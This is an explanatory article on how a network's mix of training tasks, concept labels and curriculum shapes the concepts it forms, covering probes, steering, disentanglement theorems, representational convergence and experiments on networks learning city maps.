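# Shaping Which Concepts a Model Forms by Choosing Its Mix of Training Tasks

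## What it means to shape a model's concepts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The developer chooses the examples and the measure of error, and the training procedure determines the rest, including what the network computes between input and output.

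Each layer of the network turns an input into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is the network's representation of the input, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. When a network consistently represents a property of the input or the world, such as whether a photograph shows a white wing or whether a sentence is a question, researchers say that it has a concept of that property. Networks form concepts because they help with the training tasks, so a developer who changes the tasks may change the concepts, and perhaps get ones that people can read, test and act on.

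Suppose a network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water, the network can score well by using the background. The developer then adds a second task, naming the colour of the wings. The background helps little with this task, so the network has to pass information about the wings through its layers. The developer may not need the colour answers and can discard them after training. Naming wing colour is then an auxiliary task, one added for its effect on the representation. This method depends on wing colour and background varying separately, because if every white-winged bird appeared over water, the network could use the background for both tasks.

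### How training selects what a network represents

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this kind of selection with artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks to name one of the three properties and measured how well a simple classifier could identify each property from the networks' upper layers. Even before the networks were trained, the classifier could identify all three better than chance, and colour best. Training a network on one property made that property easier to identify and the other two harder, though the classifier could still identify them to some extent.

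In the next experiment, two properties predicted the label equally well. When shape and colour always went together, colour was almost perfectly readable after training, while shape was less readable in some layers than in the untrained network. The favoured property was the one that had been easier to read before training. So a concept that would serve the task perfectly can still end up poorly represented if an easier one serves it as well. These were small networks and synthetic pictures, but the bird classifier is in the same situation, since it could rely on either the bird or a large patch of blue.

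### Directions, probes and interventions

Much of the research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activity space. If h(x) is the network's activity for input x, the assumption is that

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction standing for one concept and each α is the strength of that concept in this particular input. To find out how strongly the network registers "white wing", one projects h(x) onto the direction for white wings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have found concepts with curved or many-dimensional shapes. Networks may also hold more concepts than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, and the concepts become entangled: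 changing one disturbs another.

Researchers usually look for a concept's direction with a linear probe. They record the activity h at one layer for a few hundred labelled inputs, fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, and test the probe on new inputs. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the score depends only on the part of h that lies along w. Changes in h at right angles to w, however large, do not affect the score.

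Interventions change a network's activity while it is running. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activity, where v is often the average activity for inputs with the concept minus the average for inputs without it. Ablation removes a component, and patching copies in activity from a run on a different input. If adding the "waterbird" direction to the activity for a sparrow changes the answer to "waterbird", the direction has some causal influence on the answer. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more than that, because one intervention can change several concepts at once or produce the expected answer through an unintended mechanism.

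### Three things a developer can change

Adding tasks for their side effects is an old idea. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks on several tasks at once, with one internal layer shared by all the outputs. In a simulated driving problem, the main task was to predict the steering direction, and eight extra tasks were to predict features such as the position of the road's edges and centreline. Steering error was about 16% lower than in the best network trained on steering alone, and 28% lower than in the average one.

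Caruana's explanation is similar to the wing-colour example. A network that learns only to steer often ignores lane markings, which are small, change in appearance and are sometimes missing. If the network must also report the markings, it has to represent them, and the steering output can then use that representation. The benefit disappeared when Caruana shuffled the extra labels at random among the training cases, so it came from the content of the extra tasks. But Caruana's aim was accuracy, and he explicitly set aside whether anyone could understand what the network had learned. The driving results measure error, so they support the explanation about lane markings only indirectly.

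The most obvious way to shape a model's concepts is to choose its task mix, meaning which tasks or kinds of data go into training and in what proportion. Proportion matters because a network has limited capacity, and learning a minor task can make it worse at the main one. In a version of the method without neural networks, Caruana gave the extra tasks an adjustable weight and found that errors in predicting pneumonia risk were lowest when the extra tasks counted about as much as the main one. A language model learns by predicting text, so its task mix depends largely on its data, because predicting computer code requires different skills from predicting dialogue.

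Developers can also choose which concepts to label. In concept supervision, people or other models mark the concepts present in each example, and training penalises the network for missing them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Linear probes on a network trained only to name species got about 9% of the attributes wrong, while networks trained on the attributes themselves got about 3% wrong. Species training therefore preserved much of the attribute information, but less than direct labelling did. The gap is harder to interpret because all birds of a species carried the same attribute labels, so a probe could partly recover "white wings" by recognising the species.

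The remaining choice is the curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks or a planned change in their proportions during training. The bird network might learn wing colour first and the waterbird question later, or the reverse. Language models already train in stages: pretraining on general text, often mid-training on a smaller selected mixture, then post-training for the behaviour the developer intends. Even with a fixed mix, models learn some things before others. Barez and colleagues report that language models fit simple word statistics before more complex structure, so a curriculum modifies an order that would exist anyway.

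### Four tests of an oversight-friendly concept

Changing a network's concepts is of no use to a person overseeing it unless the new concepts have certain properties. A concept is oversight-friendly if it passes four tests:

1. A probe can read it.
2. The model uses it in producing its output.
3. A person can change it without disturbing other concepts.
4. It persists through further training.

It would be convenient if a good result on one of these carried over to the next. It doesn't.

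Bird classifiers show that a network can represent one feature well and still let another determine its predictions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In one version, the background matched the type of bird in every training image. A network trained on that version was right only 38.4% of the time on its worst group, the combination of bird and background it found hardest. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network reached 94% on its worst group.

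That result also complicates the wing-colour story, since information about the bird survived without any auxiliary task. It may have survived partly because the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which amounts to an earlier and richer task mix. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in networks trained without ImageNet weights, on images that combined an easy clue with a harder one. In two of three such datasets, the harder clue could still be read from the network. This was true even though the easy clue had matched the label in every training image and the network failed completely when the two clues disagreed. The harder clue could not be read in the third dataset, where the clues differed most in difficulty.

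Adding an auxiliary task guarantees at most that the network contains information about a concept, not that it uses that information for the main task. Koh and colleagues note that in a network with one output for species and another for wing colour, editing the wing-colour answer does not change the species answer, because the two outputs are on separate branches.

Probes can also mislead in simpler ways. A probe that seems to find grammatical categories in a language model may only be recognising individual words, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to how the requests sounded. A probe's failure to find information is little proof that the information is absent, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes,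 because it may be there in a form the probe cannot detect.

A model can have a concept before anyone can use that concept to correct its behaviour. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, took saved copies of a language model from successive points in its training, gave each a little instruction training and tried to steer it towards various emotions. Pushing along the direction for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, though the model could express anger on request well before that. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which also responded more weakly. Another model rated the emotion in the answers, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the finding that steerability came later than expression.

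An intervention that successfully changes one concept may also change others. A probe can find a combination of activity that predicts an attribute well, but Koh and colleagues point out that this is not enough to show how to change that attribute alone. Auxiliary tasks may make this problem worse. Caruana trained one network on 120 related functions and found that more closely related functions shared more internal units. This sharing lets one task help another, but it is also a reason to expect that editing one concept will disturb related ones.

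Persistence is the most awkward of the four to measure, because a probe can keep working even when the model's direction for a concept has changed. Tsatsos trained probes on four base language models, straight from pretraining, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes worked about as well as before on the main test set, where their scores changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

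*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning (training by reward), the distinction between reasoning and factual recall was still readable, but its direction had an average cosine of roughly 0.45 with the old one, an angle of about 63 degrees. Tsatsos saw almost no change in a preliminary look at other models trained by reinforcement learning, so how far a direction moves evidently depends on the training run. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on models still in training fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further steps, but a simple linear remapping between the old activity and the new restored them completely. Monitoring may therefore require recalibrating probes as training continues, but a probe's failure does not show that the concept has gone. Even a newly trained probe cannot show whether the model still uses the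 concept after the extra training.

### Explaining a finished model or training a legible one

Most interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer models that have already been trained. The work is slow and the results are partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical reconstructed mechanism explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The alternative is to make legibility an aim of training. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* argues for this approach on the grounds that problematic representations form during training, so pressure applied early can influence which ones form, whereas later analysis has to deal with whatever is there.

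Shaping a model's concepts is attractive because people could then read and correct them. If the bird classifier labels a gull as a landbird because it misidentified the wings, an overseer could find and correct the error about the wings. Concept bottleneck models, which pass every answer through labelled concepts, are designed to allow this, as is Steerling-8B, a language model trained with concept supervision. The researcher Chris Olah's proposal for "Microscope AI" is more ambitious. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* describes it as training a model purely to predict, using concepts that humans can understand, and then extracting those concepts to improve human understanding and decisions.

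In a small-scale test of this approach, Dingeto continued training a small language model, Pythia-160M, with extra outputs that reported which of a chosen set of words were present. With 64 chosen words, a new probe trained afterwards scored 0.97 to 0.99 on that content, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra outputs, and the model's text prediction barely worsened. With 512 words, the first attempt failed because the extra outputs could achieve a low error by always answering "absent". The content became more readable only after Dingeto reweighted the error so that this strategy no longer worked. As with the bird and the background, a task shapes the representation only if the network has no easier way to do well at it.

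*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* acknowledges that legibility may reduce capability, that most of the experiments are small, and that developers still need probes and similar after-the-fact tools to find out whether the training worked.

Human concepts may not be enough for capable models. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines and people form different concepts of the world, and that even a concept that looks shared will prove different on inspection. They cite the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts. Nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it. Hewitt gives a smaller example in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. After researchers taught a language model an invented word for very short answers, the model offered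 "lack" as a synonym. This looked like an error, but asking for "a lack answer" produced the terse style better than asking for a single sentence did.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and model concepts may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but should widen once they pass it. Others expect the gap to close as models grow and come to share more of our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues also cite evidence that gives some hope that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from machines. Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. Unfamiliar concepts are a harder problem for concept supervision than for inspecting a model after training, because people must have a concept before they can label it.

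## Theory: when solving many tasks forces a network to represent the underlying variables

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, a network could solve its task with whichever property was easiest to pick up, and the others could stay poorly represented. Theorists have asked when a network must represent the others too. They usually assume that a few hidden variables, such as an object's shape, colour and position, generate the data. The network receives only the image, which mixes these variables together. A disentangled representation separates them, so that changing one variable changes only one part of the representation.

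### What data alone cannot settle

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that networks cannot find the hidden variables just by learning to compress and reconstruct images, with no labels or other tasks, unless assumptions about both the model and the data are built in. Many researchers had hoped that this training would be enough by itself.

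A simple case shows why. Suppose an image depends on two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, which follow the same bell curve. Now define two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so the images could equally well have been generated from them. But changing z₁ alone changes both u and v. A representation that separates z₁ from z₂ therefore mixes u with v, and we can't tell from the images which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent continuous variables, because infinitely many alternative sets produce identical data, with every new variable depending on every old one.

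In practice, a method might still happen to favour the variables people care about. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images with known hidden variables. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also could not find a reliable way to pick out the good models without already knowing the hidden variables. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and examines which parts of the hidden structure can still be recovered without extra information.

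### How tasks supply the missing information

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* that a network that performs enough different tasks optimally must represent the variables those tasks depend on.

Their setting has D hidden variables, written together as x = (x₁, …, x_D). At each step the network receives a fresh observation of x with random noise of standard deviation σ added. A fixed function then scrambles the observation. The scrambling can be complicated, but it never turns two different observations into the same one, so it destroys no information. After t observations the network has to answer several yes-or-no questions about x, each of the form

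is cᵢ · x > bᵢ ?

Here cᵢ is a vector of weights scaled to length 1, and bᵢ is a threshold. With two hidden variables, each task divides a plane with a straight line, and the answer depends on which side x is on. The matrix C has one row of weights per task.

The theorem requires some noise and at least as many tasks as hidden variables. C must also have full rank, meaning that the boundaries face in enough different directions to cover all D dimensions. Finally, the network must be optimal, which means each output equals the true probability that the answer is yes, given the observations so far.

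The proof begins with the best possible estimate of x, which is the average of the unscrambled observations. Call it μ. If nothing was known about x beforehand, the remaining uncertainty is σ/√t in every direction. The correct probability for task i then depends only on the distance kᵢ between μ and the boundary, measured against that uncertainty:

pᵢ = Φ(kᵢ ÷ (σ/√t)), where kᵢ = cᵢ · μ − bᵢ

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when μ lies exactly on the boundary. Since it never stops climbing, each probability corresponds to exactly one distance:

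kᵢ = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)

With two hidden variables, knowing one distance places μ somewhere on a line. A second distance, from a boundary facing another way, gives a second line, and μ is where they cross. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to locating a phone from its distances to several cell towers. For any number of variables, the solution is

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(k + b)

where k and b list the distances and thresholds. Anyone who knows the tasks, the noise level and the number of observations can therefore calculate the hidden variables, as well as the observations allow, from the network's outputs alone.

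The network computes those outputs from its internal activity, so the activity must contain μ too. A network typically produces a probability by taking a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's activity and passing the sum through an S-shaped function. That function has nearly the same shape as Φ, so applying its inverse to the outputs nearly undoes Φ, and μ is approximately a linear function of that layer's activity. A linear probe can therefore read every hidden variable from that layer. Earlier layers must also contain the information, but perhaps in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

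### A worked example

Suppose there are two hidden variables, the tasks are "x₁ above 0" and "x₂ above 0", and σ/√t is 0.2. If the network outputs 0.69 for the first task and 0.16 for the second, applying the inverse normal CDF gives about 0.50 and −0.99. Multiplying by 0.2 gives signed distances from the two boundaries of about 0.1 and −0.2. Because each task compares a single variable with zero, these distances are the coordinates of μ.

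Without the second task, the output of 0.69 still determines x₁ = 0.1, but it would be the same for (0.1, −0.2), (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.4). A network that discarded x₂ entirely could still be optimal.

Adding a second task does not always help determine x₂. If the second task is "x₁ above 0.3", the point lies 0.2 below the threshold, and the network outputs 0.69 for the first task and 0.16 for the second. Both outputs depend only on x₁, so x₂ remains undetermined. Although there are two tasks and two variables, the boundaries are parallel, so C does not have full rank. The task "x₁ + x₂ above 0" would work instead. Its correct output is about 0.36, which implies that x₁ + x₂ is −0.1. Since x₁ is 0.1, x₂ must be −0.2. The network therefore has to represent x₂, even though neither task tests x₂ on its own.

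The example also shows why the theorem needs noise. Without noise, the correct outputs are exactly 1 and 0 for both (0.1, −0.2) and (0.4, −0.01), so the network only has to represent which quadrant the point is in. Noise makes points near a boundary harder to classify, so the correct degree of confidence depends on the point's distance from the boundary.

### Tests on trained networks

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theory on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and on small single-layer transformers built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The transformers received noisy numbers instead of text. The basic experiment used two hidden variables, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and 20 observations with noise of 0.2. A fixed random network scrambled the observations.

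After training, they fitted a linear probe using points from three quarters of the plane and tested it on the remaining quarter. In the recurrent networks, the probe explained a median of 96% of the variance in the hidden variables there, compared with 97% for a probe fitted on all four quarters. Both scores are close to the maximum of about 97.6% given by their formula, which is below 100% because 20 noisy observations do not determine x exactly. However, the networks had trained on all four quarters, so only the probe was tested on a quarter it had not seen.

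The predicted threshold also appeared. The probes did poorly when there were fewer tasks than hidden variables, but could read the variables from transformers almost perfectly once the numbers were equal. Recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many variables. The theory also predicts that the directions for different variables approach right angles when there are many more tasks than variables and the boundaries are random. Recurrent networks followed this pattern, but in transformers the directions were already close to right angles with as many tasks as variables.

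Recurrent networks trained without noise did not form a two-dimensional map of the hidden variables. Training with more noise than usual lowered classification accuracy to the low 90s per cent but made the hidden variables easier to read in the unseen quarter. A developer who chose between noise levels by training accuracy would therefore pick a network whose hidden variables are harder to read. Networks trained on three tasks with extra noise did about as well as those trained on twelve tasks with less.

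Probes worked very well even when x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of up to 0.97 in training, and failed sharply only when the correlation was perfect. This suggests that a small number of white-winged birds over land could be enough for the bird classifier to separate wings from background. But these networks were trained on 24 tasks that together depended on both variables, and training a network only to identify waterbirds puts much less pressure on it to represent wings and background separately.

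Whether a network represents the hidden variables also depends on how the tasks are presented. In another experiment, Vafidis and colleagues gave a recurrent network two tasks and a signal indicating which one to perform on each trial. The network formed a separate line of internal states for each task, and the two hidden variables could no longer be decoded from its activity. Alternating between batches of two task families, one with straight boundaries and one with curved ones, worked better. The probe then explained 94% of the variance in the unseen quarter, but each family included many boundaries. Training on many tasks may therefore not be enough if the network can handle each one separately.

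No trained network is exactly optimal, but the theorem allows for some error. If the mistakes in the outputs are independent and average to zero, the error in the recovered variables shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. But a network that relies on a shortcut, such as the background, will be wrong in the same way on every task where the background seems to predict the answer, so adding more such tasks will not average the error away.

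### Fewer representations for more tasks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They expect models that learn more tasks to become more alike and to converge on a statistical model of the world that produced their data.

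A representation that supports ten tasks also supports any five of them, so adding tasks can rule out representations but never add new ones. The representations that remain can still be very different. In the worked example, a network could rotate or stretch its internal map of (x₁, x₂) and adjust its output weights to compensate, without changing any answer. Huh and colleagues therefore rely on two further pressures. They expect larger models to be better at finding the best representation, and they expect networks, especially large ones, to tend toward simple solutions.

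Huh and colleagues compared 78 existing vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. When language models were given captions and vision models the matching pictures, the better language models also agreed more with the vision models about which items were similar. Agreement reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. The models also differed in many ways besides the number of tasks. Experiments on city coordinates in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) varied the tasks directly and give the hypothesis partial support.

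Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measure similarity. Wider models can score higher by chance because their representations have more dimensions, and deeper models can because they have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance score by shuffling which picture went with which caption, and corrected for it in 204 pairs of models. The correction reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall geometric similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour agreement and ability was about 0.85 both before and after.

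Capable models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but there is little evidence that they arrange the whole space in the same way. Steering depends on that larger arrangement, because a "white wing" direction is useful only if it works for both gulls and sparrows. The convergence that Gröger and colleagues found therefore gives little reason to expect different models to have matching directions for a concept.

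### What follows for steering

The theorem implies that probes will work, and also that every output of an optimal network depends on the estimate of x. Moving the activity from its usual state for x₁ = 0.1 to its usual state for x₁ = 0.2, with x₂ fixed, would therefore change every answer that depends on x₁ to match the new value. Vafidis and colleagues tested whether the variables could be read from the activity and tested the geometry of the representation, but they did not test such edits.

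The difficulty is finding the right edit, because steering along the direction of even a perfect probe can disturb other variables. In the earlier example with the tasks "x₁ above 0" and "x₁ + x₂ above 0", suppose the network's activity is just two numbers, the distances from the two boundaries. A linear probe reads x₁ perfectly from the first number alone, so someone who wants to raise x₁ by 0.1 might add 0.1 to that number and leave the second unchanged. But the second number records x₁ + x₂, which stays at −0.1. Raising x₁ from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore lowers x₂ from −0.2 to −0.3.

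Changing x₁ alone requires raising both numbers in the right proportion. The common method of subtracting average activities, described in the previous section, would find that proportion if x₁ and x₂ varied independently in the examples. If they tended to rise together, the difference would also include some of x₂. With "x₁ above 0" and "x₂ above 0" as the tasks, the simple edit would have worked. Both pairs of tasks satisfy the theorem and make both variables readable, but this second pair makes editing easier.

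Many tasks with boundaries in random directions reduce this problem. As the directions for the variables approach right angles and similar lengths, the best direction for reading a variable becomes nearly the same as the best direction for changing it. This is a reason to include more varied tasks than reading alone requires. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves a related result for networks that learn from unlabelled data: the directions for several yes-or-no properties are nearly at right angles if the network captures the properties well, the properties are almost uncorrelated, and the input leaves little doubt about them. Waterbirds and water backgrounds are strongly correlated in the bird photographs, so their directions may well overlap even in a network that represents both clearly.

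Right angles still do not determine which variables a person should name. If we replace x₁ and x₂ with their scaled sum and difference, as in the argument about unlabelled images, the boundaries are still straight, the noise still has the same spread in every direction, and the theorem still applies. The theorem recovers the plane the tasks use, but people have to supply the axes. A small set of labelled examples may be enough to identify them, because any straight axis in the plane is linearly readable.

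People's concepts may not be straight axes in that plane. Suppose each task is to decide whether the size of a reward multiplied by its probability exceeds some threshold. The boundaries between yes and no are curved when plotted against size and probability, but straight when plotted against their logarithms. Vafidis and colleagues argue that their result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is slight compared with the noise. When the curvature is greater, the theorem favours whatever variables make the tasks simple, which may not be the ones people would choose.

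The theorem also does not assign variables to individual units. Vafidis and colleagues found that single units in their trained networks responded to both hidden variables, and they see no reason to prefer one variable per unit. Getting units that people can name requires an extra constraint. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) adds a layer that all the information must pass through. Its units form groups, and only the most active unit in each group can be on. The paper considers hidden variables, such as colour or shape, that take a few separate values. If the groups match the variables in number and size, and the network solves a sufficiently varied set of tasks perfectly, then each group must represent one variable and each unit one of its values. The groups can match the variables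 in any order, so someone still has to work out which group represents colour.

Such networks are hard to train. With five variables of five values each and 30 tasks, three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, and all three produced the clean code the proof predicts. On pictures of coloured shapes, three of five runs separated all 29 values, and the other two separated 26 and 28. Gutheil and colleagues also tried groups with more units than necessary, since a developer rarely knows how many values a variable has. Four of five runs still produced a clean code. In the fifth, the network used spare units in one variable's group to carry information about another variable, so a person reading that group would have missed part of what it represented.

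### Variables that no task needs

The theorem covers only variables that affect the answers to the tasks. Gutheil and colleagues added five hidden variables that changed the input but did not affect any task's answer. All five networks still solved the tasks and recovered the relevant variables. The irrelevant variables were noise to be filtered out. If wing colour were one of them, the theory would not guarantee that an overseer could find it in the network.

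It might survive anyway, depending on how the network is built. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one internal layer on four clusters of random points. Two clusters had one label and two had the other. The networks differed only in their activation function, the formula each unit applies to its weighted input. One group used tanh, which levels off at both ends, and the other used ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones.

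Both groups learned the labels. Alleman and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could separate the clusters in ways the task had never required. During training, this became easier in the ReLU networks and harder in the tanh networks, although it remained possible in both. They traced the difference to how the units learn. A ReLU unit learns nothing from inputs that leave it switched off, so it tends to specialise in the clusters it already responds to and to distinguish them even from clusters with the same label. In tanh networks, training pushes nearly all the units towards the difference between the labels. Adding noise to the training inputs could also make tanh networks keep more of the original structure. Whether a network retains wing colour when no task requires it may therefore depend on its activation function or the amount of noise in its training data.

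## Small networks trained on different sets of tasks

The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues applies to a network that already answers every question optimally. It does not establish whether training will produce such a network, or how the hidden variables will be arranged inside it. Park examines both questions in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, using a world that consists of the positions of 5,075 cities on a flat map. Because these positions are known, Park can compare a network's internal map with the real one. Park also chooses which tasks each network is trained on, and so can trace differences between the networks' maps to their training.

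### Learning where cities are from questions about them

The cities are real, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park gave every city a random code between 0 and 9999, so the code carries no information about location, and generated seven kinds of geometry question. A typical line of training text is "dist(c_865,c_4879)=769". The networks were small transformers that read such lines one character at a time and learned to predict the next, as a language model does. They never received coordinates. In a million distance questions, each city appears about 400 times, each time with its distance from another city, which is in principle enough to reconstruct the map.

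| Task | Question | Arrangement of the cities after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Often a two-dimensional sheet |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Often a two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Small local clusters |
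| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline around several others? | A diffuse spread |
| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | None, because the network did not learn the task |

Each network had six layers and fewer than two million weights, and trained on 42 million lines in total. Each task supplied only a million different lines, so a network with one task went through its data 42 times, while a network with all seven went through its data six times. Networks with more tasks therefore saw more different lines in the same amount of training, and the design does not separate that advantage from the effect of the tasks themselves.

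To see what the networks had learned, Park recorded the activity in the fifth layer just after a network had read a city's code. Linear probes could recover the city's coordinates almost perfectly from networks trained on any one of the first six tasks, so probes alone would not distinguish these networks.

They look very different under principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which activity varies most. Plotting the cities along those directions gave the arrangements in the table. The plots varied somewhat with the random starting weights, but each task's type of arrangement stayed recognisable.

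The distance task produced threads, the arrangement least like the others. This is surprising because the distances between all pairs of cities determine the whole map, apart from shifting, rotating or flipping it. Training on perimeters tended to produce a sheet, even though a perimeter is a sum of distances. The logical requirements of a task are evidently a poor guide to the arrangement a network will use, and Park has no explanation for the difference.

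The arrangements were also essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept improving for much longer. If this holds more widely, a task added late may have little influence on the arrangement, so the order of training would matter.

Cities whose codes began with zero formed their own clusters, so geography was not the only influence on the map. Park excluded these cities from the analysis and guesses that the networks treated a leading zero as a sign that the digits were a label, since no numerical answer starts with zero. If so, the way a code was written affected how the networks represented roughly a tenth of the cities.

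### Comparing two networks with CKA

Two networks can represent the same map with different units, so comparing them unit by unit can miss the similarity. Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks relate the inputs to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) adapted CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

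The calculation starts by subtracting the average activity from each city's activity, so that the cities are centred on zero. Then one takes the dot product of the activities for every pair of cities. It is positive if the two cities lie in similar directions from the centre, and negative if they lie in opposite directions. This gives a square table K for the first network, with one row and one column per city, and a table L for the second. The score is

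CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all entries. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a network's map or enlarging it evenly does not affect the score.

Stretching the map in one direction changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, partly because they had proved that a score unaffected by any such stretching cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

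Suppose four cities form a square and network A represents them that way, while network B records only whether each city is east or west. The dot products in A are 2 for a city with itself, −2 for opposite corners and 0 for neighbouring corners. Those in B are 1 for cities on the same side and −1 otherwise. The CKA formula gives B a score against A of 16 ÷ √(32 × 16), or about 0.71. Network C records both coordinates but stretches the map threefold from east to west, and its score against A is about 0.78. The two scores are close even though C keeps both coordinates and B loses the north–south one. CKA is therefore most useful for comparing sets of networks measured in the same way, and a probe is needed to establish which variables a network has kept.

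### How a second task changes the map

Excluding the failed crossing networks, the similarity between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48. Training each network on two tasks raised the similarity to about 0.85 for networks with no task in common. This was nearly as high as the similarity between networks trained on the same two tasks from different random weights, which was at least 0.89. Adding a third task made little further difference. These results are controlled evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, though for only one type of network and one type of data.

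Chance similarity cannot explain the rise. Gröger and colleagues showed that unrelated representations get a CKA score of up to roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 256 dimensions and about 4,500 cities, this limit is less than 0.06, and it is the same for every network compared. Picking the best-matching layers cannot have raised the scores either, because Park compared the same layer throughout.

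It is less clear what changed inside the networks. CKA depends heavily on the directions in which activity varies most. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single example far from the rest can make the score between two otherwise identical representations drop sharply, even if the move doesn't affect the next layer. A modest signal can also be perfectly readable but barely affect the score.

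The coordinates were already readable in nearly all the single-task networks. A companion paper, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, reports that training on several tasks increases the magnitude of the linear map until it dominates the main directions of variation. The networks may therefore converge in large part because a map that each already had becomes a larger part of its activity.

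That is still useful to an overseer. After the network was trained on all seven tasks, a recognisable map of the world appeared in the plain PCA plot. To fit a probe, someone has to suspect that the network represents location and then supply the true coordinates of several thousand cities, whereas PCA needs no labels. A richer task mix could therefore reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for, if enough of the tasks use that concept to make it prominent.

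### A task that needs company

A network trained only on the crossing task stayed near chance accuracy, and probes never found the coordinates in it. But the same network learned to answer crossing questions when Park also trained it on any one of the other tasks.

Crossing depends on the positions of four cities, so it requires the map at least as much as the distance task does, but the network had difficulty learning the map. Park thinks the network learned the format of the answers and then stopped improving. A true-or-false answer about four unknown positions provides very little information about where any one of them should go. This may be why a second task helped so much, though Park did not test this explanation.

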